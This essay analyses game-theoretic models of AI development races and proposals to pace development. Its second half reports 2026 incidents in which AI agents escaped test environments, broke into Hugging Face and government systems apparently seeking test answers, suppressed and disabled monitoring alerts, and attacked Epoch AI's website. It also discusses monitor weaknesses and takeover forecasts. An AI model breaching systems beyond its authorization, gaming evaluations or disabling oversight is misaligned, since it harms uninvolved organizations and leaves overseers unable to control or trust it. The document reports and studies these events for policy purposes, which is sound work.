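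Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002) showed that rivals may also wait. In her model, two firms can each pay to start research on the same patent, whose value changes randomly. The first firm to start may take years to make the discovery, so the other can start later and still win. But once one firm has started, the other has less reason to wait, because its rival could win the patent at any time. The first investment therefore starts the race, and both firms may prefer to start it late. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints near the end.

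Suppose the research costs 100, each active firm has about a 4 percent chance a year of making the discovery, and the interest rate is 4 percent. If the patent's value has a volatility of 20 percent and no trend, a lone firm should start when the patent is worth 400. If two firms compete, one starts when the patent is worth about 253, not far above the break-even value of 200. At a volatility of 40 percent, a lone firm should start at about 746, but two rivals can both wait until about 1,120.

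A firm that loses this race loses only the 100 it spent on research.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan notes that earlier option games, including a 2003 paper by Huisman and Kort, limited a firm's loss to its investment. Tan (2026) replaces that limited loss with a disaster that both rivals suffer.

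In his model, two actors, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays I. With probability p the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other actor, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

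An actor that expects its rival to deploy will want to go first if the leader's payoff is larger. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. The actor deploys if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)p].

Without a rival, the actor would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0, and would deploy only if V exceeds [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p]. A planner who adds up both actors' payoffs counts the disaster twice and requires V to exceed [I + 2(1 − p)D] / p.

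The table gives these thresholds when I is 1, p is 0.9 and the winner takes the whole prize.

| Cost of disaster to each actor | Threshold with a rival | Threshold for a lone actor | Threshold for a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 | 223.3 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If the disaster would cause a loss of 100 and the prize is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Each therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

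The region grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan states this conclusion correctly in words, but he reverses the subtraction in his formal statement. He writes that the rival's threshold minus the lone actor's increases with D, but that difference falls, and the lone actor's threshold minus the rival's increases.

He contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives if its enemy does too. Waiting there is worth about 0, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI model, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting, because he assumes that if one actor waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of ruin.

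### An actor that thinks itself safer

The disaster matters again if an actor thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it estimates its own chance of deploying safely at 90 percent and its rival's at 89 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, its threshold falls from 1.1 to 0. If it estimates its rival's chance at 85 percent, it will deploy even without a prize, because its average loss is 11 if it leads and 15 if it follows. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

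This reasoning is sound if the actor really is safer and its rival is about to deploy. But each of two rivals can believe it is the safer one, and the worse they expect a disaster to be, the more each will hurry.

The effect also works in the other direction. An actor that put its own chance at 85 percent and its rival's at 90 would wait until the prize was worth 7.1. The cost of disaster drops out completely only if both actors are equally safe.

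### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes that a regulator require the leader to post money in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond before it deploys. The follower would post nothing, so this cost would not cancel out when a firm compares leading with following. A deposit of 2D, or 200 in the example, would raise the threshold with a rival to the planner's 23.3, and a deposit of 50 would raise it to 6.7.

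His text and his formula differ on when the leader loses the deposit. In the text, an actor loses it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In the formula, the leader loses it only if the system fails. If an uncertified actor were certain to lose the deposit, 20 would deter it as much as 200 does in the formula. But an actor with a certificate would risk no deposit, so the rule could be no more reliable than the certifier.

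He accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks deposits are more practical for large but survivable accidents. He also accepts that an actor might willingly forfeit the money to win total dominance. When the actors are governments, it also isn't clear who could hold a great power's deposit or refuse to return it.

His other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed a large enough share, neither actor would gain much by going first. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 48 percent to raise the threshold to 23.3. A share of 25 percent would raise it only to 2.2, so a token payment would do little. Tan suggests a treaty version of the "windfall clause", a promise to distribute the gains from AGI. But he assumes the winner will dominate its rival militarily and economically, and a rival in that position could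 hardly force the winner to pay.

### Would a small disaster stop the race?

Tan argues that a limited AI accident would speed up the race among actors who each think they are the safer one, whereas many people expect it to frighten developers into slowing down. In his view, the accident would raise each actor's estimate of D, which plays no part in the decision to go first. He makes an exception for an accident that leads governments to introduce deposits or prize sharing.

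The actors could also learn from an accident that deployment is less safe than they thought, but this has little effect on rivals in his model. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold with a rival would rise only from 1.1 to 2, while the lone actor's would rise from 12.2 to 102.

### What the comparison leaves out

V moves randomly in the model, but its volatility doesn't affect any of the thresholds because Tan compares payoffs at a single moment. He leaves it to later research to value the option to wait. The lone actor's threshold of 12.2 is therefore only the break-even point of the textbook rule. Under the assumptions that made the lone firm wait for 200, this actor should wait for about 24.4, even if deployment never became safer.

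The more serious omission is the option for both actors to wait. In the model, safety improves with research time, so a joint delay would raise p, the chance of safe deployment. Suppose the prize is worth 5 and the delay would raise p from 90 to 99 percent. If each actor is then equally likely to lead, each can expect to gain about 1, before discounting. Deploying first today has an expected loss of 6.5, so an actor that expects its rival to wait should wait too.

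Such a delay is fragile, though. As its end approaches, each actor gains by deploying just before the other, and an actor that foresees this has a reason to deploy even earlier. Two rivals that agree to wait therefore also need to settle who will deploy afterward or how they will divide the prize. Tan makes a related point about monitoring. An actor can be cautious while it sees that its rival is far behind, but a rival that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

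He also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 lasted only months, but that is weak evidence about a system that could improve itself or disable a rival's defenses. If followers could catch up, as they can in the patent race, the pressure to go first would be lower.

The planner's threshold is probably too low because it includes only the disaster's harm to the two actors, and most victims of a global catastrophe would belong to neither.

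### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organization RAND, models two rival countries that each choose between care and speed. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A careful country facing a fast one wins with a lower probability, x. If either country chooses speed, both lose c because of the extra danger.

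Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels out, as the loss from disaster does in Tan's model. The country then gains 20 by accelerating too, however large c is. If the rival is careful, c appears only in the second row, so the country should also be careful if c is more than 20. In general, restraint by both countries is stable if c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone.

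When c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. When c is above 20, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and what each country does depends on what it expects of the other. A small disaster could lead to restraint by convincing both governments that c is above 20, but not if each still expected the other to accelerate.

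Tan says the conclusions differ because Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while his own actors are already racing. This fits the algebra, but whether a rival would actually go on regardless depends on that rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see a trust dilemma even among states that expect superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. They argue that if states also put survival first, the same assumptions that seem to justify a race make cooperation the better strategy.

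Both entries in the right-hand column include c, so it cancels when they are compared. This depends on the assumption that a second fast project adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that later work could change. If the danger doubled when both countries accelerated, the bottom right entry would be 60 − 2c, and a country should then be careful even against a fast rival if c is more than 20.

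They also consider countries that invest round after round without knowing when AGI will arrive. Restraint is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that careful development yields more in the meantime. Suppose c is only 10, so accelerating alone would gain a country 10 if AGI arrived that round, but careful development yields 1 more in each round without AGI. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 9 percent. If acceleration yields more in the meantime, as it may for companies that sell each new model, the returns before AGI arrives favor racing instead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include shared risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

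### Choosing a speed and watching the rival

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

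Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. A year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, so profits grow by about 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both pace. If the disaster risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety, their behavior depends on its size:

- Below about 5 percent a year, the firms race, because the growth they would lose by pacing outweighs the danger.
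- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from them alone.
- Above 10 percent, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, since a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Danger can lead these firms to hold back because, unlike the actors in Tan's model, they can wait and then respond to what the other does. But they count only their own lost profits. They would race at a 4 percent annual risk of disaster, which gives a better than even chance of disaster within twenty years. A government that cared about the victims should not accept the firms' judgment.

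Pacing also depends on whether the firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new model, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15 percent, a disaster risk of 7 percent a year sustains pacing if progress stays hidden for less than about 4.7 years. If the risk is 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

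Trust between rivals also matters. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would favor a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so."

In this second model, a firm that stops can't start again, and neither firm knows whether its rival is a type that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If it is high, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

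Better monitoring does not always help. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore make an immediate stop by both firms impossible to sustain. It becomes sustainable again once monitoring is fast enough that each firm is willing to stop without waiting for the other.

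## June to December 2026: accidents, pauses and proposals to slow development

Models of rivalry assume that both sides already know how large the danger of moving too fast is. In the summer of 2026, AI companies got some direct evidence about that danger. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them and entered other organizations' systems. Iterative deployment relies on learning after release, but these failures happened during the companies' own tests and training runs.

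### What the agents did and who noticed

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and stayed for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes Hugging Face's investigation, which traced about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

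Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI investigated internally, asked Hugging Face to cancel some access, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, that by OpenAI's own account it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, eight days after the last traced action.

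OpenAI could have known much sooner. It later concluded that the behavior had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

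Outsiders have examined only part of this history. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so most of what is known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI.

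On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days later. By then, OpenAI had investigated the July attack, published a long report on it and begun to repair its safeguards. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that an agent had read nonpublic files and written files to an internal government server, and that Australia had begun a forensic investigation. The government can restore or delete files on a server, but if an agent copied private information, nobody can make it private again. Whether the loss is recoverable therefore depends on what the investigators find.

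On July 30 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Outsiders therefore learned of the earliest tests three to four months after they happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, and that other incidents in the industry, including those at Anthropic, were less severe. If so, the three organizations could probably recover, although this assessment comes from the company responsible.

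In the pilot example, the firm that runs the pilot bears the loss if it fails. Here the losses fell first on organizations that had no part in deciding to run the tests, though OpenAI and Anthropic lost some time and reputation. James Short had raised this problem in objecting to Wildavsky's case for bold trials.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such accidents are. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by November but told investigators about more than 80. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still investigating far more cases. AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue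 AI behaviour*.

The best available rate comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent (cited in Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). The rate in ordinary use may be very different.

### Developers stop, and start again

In August 2026 OpenAI halted some of its work, which it had never had to do with the release of GPT-2. It announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

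On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in one of its training runs got limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing problems but still had no reliable way to act on them. The delay did little harm in this case, but a more capable agent could do much more in two hours.

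OpenAI responded by stopping the training of its most capable models. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The August pauses had not prevented releases either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. A developer that pauses training can keep selling its finished models, so these short pauses show only that it can stop when it has little to lose by stopping.

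The pauses are weak evidence against Tan's claim that a small disaster would speed up the race, since both companies kept competing. Adner and Levinthal's test is whether a firm abandons projects, and by that test the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence, though it may have been only a postponement. By November people were waiting for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Inc. Russia said was also reportedly delayed. OpenAI had not confirmed that the delay was related to the accidents.

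### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI resumed the paused training on October 1 and explained its reasons on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had first told teams of its own agents to try to escape from the strengthened environments. According to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting.

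This was a serious test, similar to the attempt that the National Institutes of Health funded in the 1970s to create a dangerous organism on purpose. But the biologists relaxed their rules after that attempt had mostly failed, whereas OpenAI restarted after its agents had succeeded, on the grounds that it had since closed the routes they used. Closing those routes makes the environment safer, but it can't show how many others exist.

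OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that its tests had found no easy way for agents to both get online and hide their activity from its monitors. This is less than a claim of complete containment, because agents might still get online by a route that is difficult to exploit, or by an easy one that the monitors can see. The safety of the restart therefore depends on the monitors working and on someone stopping the run quickly after an alarm.

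Two disclosures in October gave reason to doubt the monitors. Early in the month OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which the lawsuit noted (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). On October 22 METR and Redwood described several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

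OpenAI has since given more outside evaluators access through a pilot program, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups can examine experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. An evaluator with this access can check much of what OpenAI claims but could still miss a warning from outside the agreed period, just as the review of July 7 to 13 would have missed one from May.

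Another accident followed on October 20, this time outside the large AI companies. About 40 agents belonging to a research company, Trajectory Labs, tried to get confidential data from the website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch AI noticed the agents while they were active. Trajectory Labs said they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this (AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand account). If they did run on that model, a safe training environment at the developer isn't enough, because a customer can create similar pressure with a finished model.

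A court may eventually impose the stopping rule that the companies lack. California's suit, filed on November 16, asks for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests and develops models. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. That is too little to change the decisions of a company this size, so the order matters more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

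### Good staging or good luck?

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)), and there is a good case for this reading. The attack came mainly from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). OpenAI concludes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack. On this view, staged commitment worked as intended, because the failure came early, did limited damage, and taught the company to isolate its tests better before it trained a more dangerous model.

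But nobody had set a limit on the damage in advance. The biologists of the 1970s tested weakened bacteria so that a failure of containment would probably do little harm, whereas OpenAI tested a highly capable model with fewer safeguards than its products have. Developers reduce safeguards in such tests because they can't measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But this made the test environment, which failed, the main barrier to harm.

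After that, the harm was limited largely by the agents' aims and abilities. Amodei argues that agents with the same aims but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents might be able to take and keep control of computers across the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast may be wrong, but the lack of a larger loss in July is poor evidence against it, because the agents did not have those abilities then.

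The number of survived accidents doesn't help much either. Even if there had been 80, Laplace's rule would give a 1.2 percent chance that the next accident would be catastrophic, and about an even chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 80. Those figures assume the next accidents resemble the earlier ones, but OpenAI reported in November that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press.

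Staging therefore produced the warning, but it wasn't the reason the loss was small. The accidents also change what should count as a stage. Under OpenAI's theory of iterative deployment, the important decisions come at release, when the public first encounters a new model. But in July, the public encountered one during a test. If a developer can lose control of a model before release, it needs to work out the possible loss and set a rule for stopping before each major test and training run.

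### Amodei's proposal to pace development

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask companies to halt training.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.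 Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not plan, deceive or attack computers well enough for researchers to study those dangers. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent the dangers. This is an argument about dependent learning, in which the useful evidence appears only in fairly capable models. If that is right, the best time to slow down is after those models exist and before more dangerous ones do. That interval might be short, and a developer near the end of it could easily think it was only halfway through.

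In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still regards stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

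He also argues that companies' actions can change the chance of disaster, so building AI is unlike rolling dice. Jones's simplest model treats that chance as fixed. He is surely right that companies can change it, but this helps his case only if they can lower it enough in the time they have.

### Objections from both directions

President Trump rejected slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Alberto reports both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The American fear of losing the lead has most force if a brief lead decides everything, as Tan assumes. The Chinese side has some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States can slow down without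 losing its lead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from a model OpenAI had never released.

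Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have made a more general case for wide access. They argued that the future will be safer if more people can help prepare society for AI, and compared this with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving. This is close to Wildavsky's view, and this approach works well for harms that are separate and repeated. Engineers could learn from one car crash because it left other cars, roads and the engineers themselves unharmed.

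Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi supports most of the proposed rules but says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that companies can build AI safely, and doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and then stop. He adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. His objection concerns the fourth condition. A promise to stop is worth much more if the company says in advance what evidence would make it stop and lets someone else judge that evidence.

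### A monthly cap on the risk of catastrophe

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a rule of this kind. Outside assessors would estimate each leading company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. Gan describes this and three alternatives from the same group:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power used to serve customers
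- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
- a delay, such as nine months, before companies may use a new model for AI research.

Under a cap of 1 percent a month, three companies that each used their full allowance for 18 months would together have a 42 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The cap would also have to hold while rivals kept working. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped.

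Gan uses a model to examine when a government can promise both a deadline for development and a ceiling on the monthly danger of an irreversible loss of control over AI. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work.

Danger comes from two sources in the model. *State hazard* is the danger of running a model that already exists, and it adds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance and not on how long it takes. The total danger per month is

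(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both kinds of danger.

The distinction matters because slowing down, by itself, can raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose running today's models adds 0.01 to the danger each month, and advancing to the next level adds 0.12 in total. If the advance takes a year, the danger adds up to 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. If it takes two years, the danger adds up to 0.36 and the chance is 30 percent. Slowing down helps only if safety research done in the extra time reduces the danger enough. If that research cut the two-year total in half, to 0.18, the chance would be 16 percent.

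### How productive safety research has to be

In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed development period takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the danger coming in the last three months. The ceiling on risk is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and full-speed development would exceed it after about 13 months. The deadline for each level of capability is 12 months after full-speed development would have reached it, since a rival could take the lead if the delay were longer.

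Gan measures the productivity of safety research by how much danger it removes. At the "fitted" rate, each month of research at the usual level of spending removes 8.3 percent of all remaining later danger. A year of additional research before development continues would remove 64 percent, and the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause would remove about 3 percent. At half the fitted rate, the year would remove 40 percent.

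Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted rate with every chip devoted to safety research, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted rate, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

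Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because a company that devotes every chip to safety can't also build the next model. Gan therefore examines a policy that a company could carry out, in which it spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research and then follows the full-speed path one year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, development that would have needed half the company's chips at the start then needs only an eighth, and the company can use the rest for safety.

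This policy satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted rate. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At full speed, it is 75 percent at the fitted rate and would be higher at 0.69. But under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A private company would be unlikely to survive that long without revenue unless someone else funded it.

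Better evidence about how productive safety research is would reduce the value customers lose to safety measures. If the government knew that research worked at the fitted rate, the company could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Small experiments on how well safety research works may therefore be very valuable, even if they don't make any model safer themselves.

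### When to pause

Bostrom recommended developing AI quickly and pausing just before deployment. In Gan's main scenario, however, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with capability researchers' chips moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The same kind of pause raises that chance if it starts after about month 17. By then the existing model is dangerous to run, and little further danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

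The two recommendations differ partly because Bostrom assumes that a finished system cannot do great harm before deployment, while Gan assumes that it is dangerous as soon as it runs. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption. But a later pause is better if researchers learn much more from stronger models, as Amodei believes they do, and if their earlier lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months, though waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

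All these figures depend on forecasters' judgments. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the rival's year from the AI Futures Project. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the same group's guess that a system of outside assessments would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent, and assumes that such a system would work like a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

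Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The figure of 0.57 stays the same at these lower estimates, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the chance at full speed is 5 percent and the ceiling stays at 0.049 a month, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by about half, instead of by a factor of 57, and about a tenth of the fitted productivity would make both promises possible. So whether a government can promise safety without falling behind depends heavily on a probability that experts put anywhere from 5 to 75 percent.

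The model also assumes that companies obey the rule and that assessors can tell when they don't. To enforce a ceiling, an assessor would have to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened, at a company that controls what the assessor sees. When OpenAI announced in October that training had resumed, METR and Redwood had not yet done the much simpler job of verifying whether it had fixed the weaknesses they had found.
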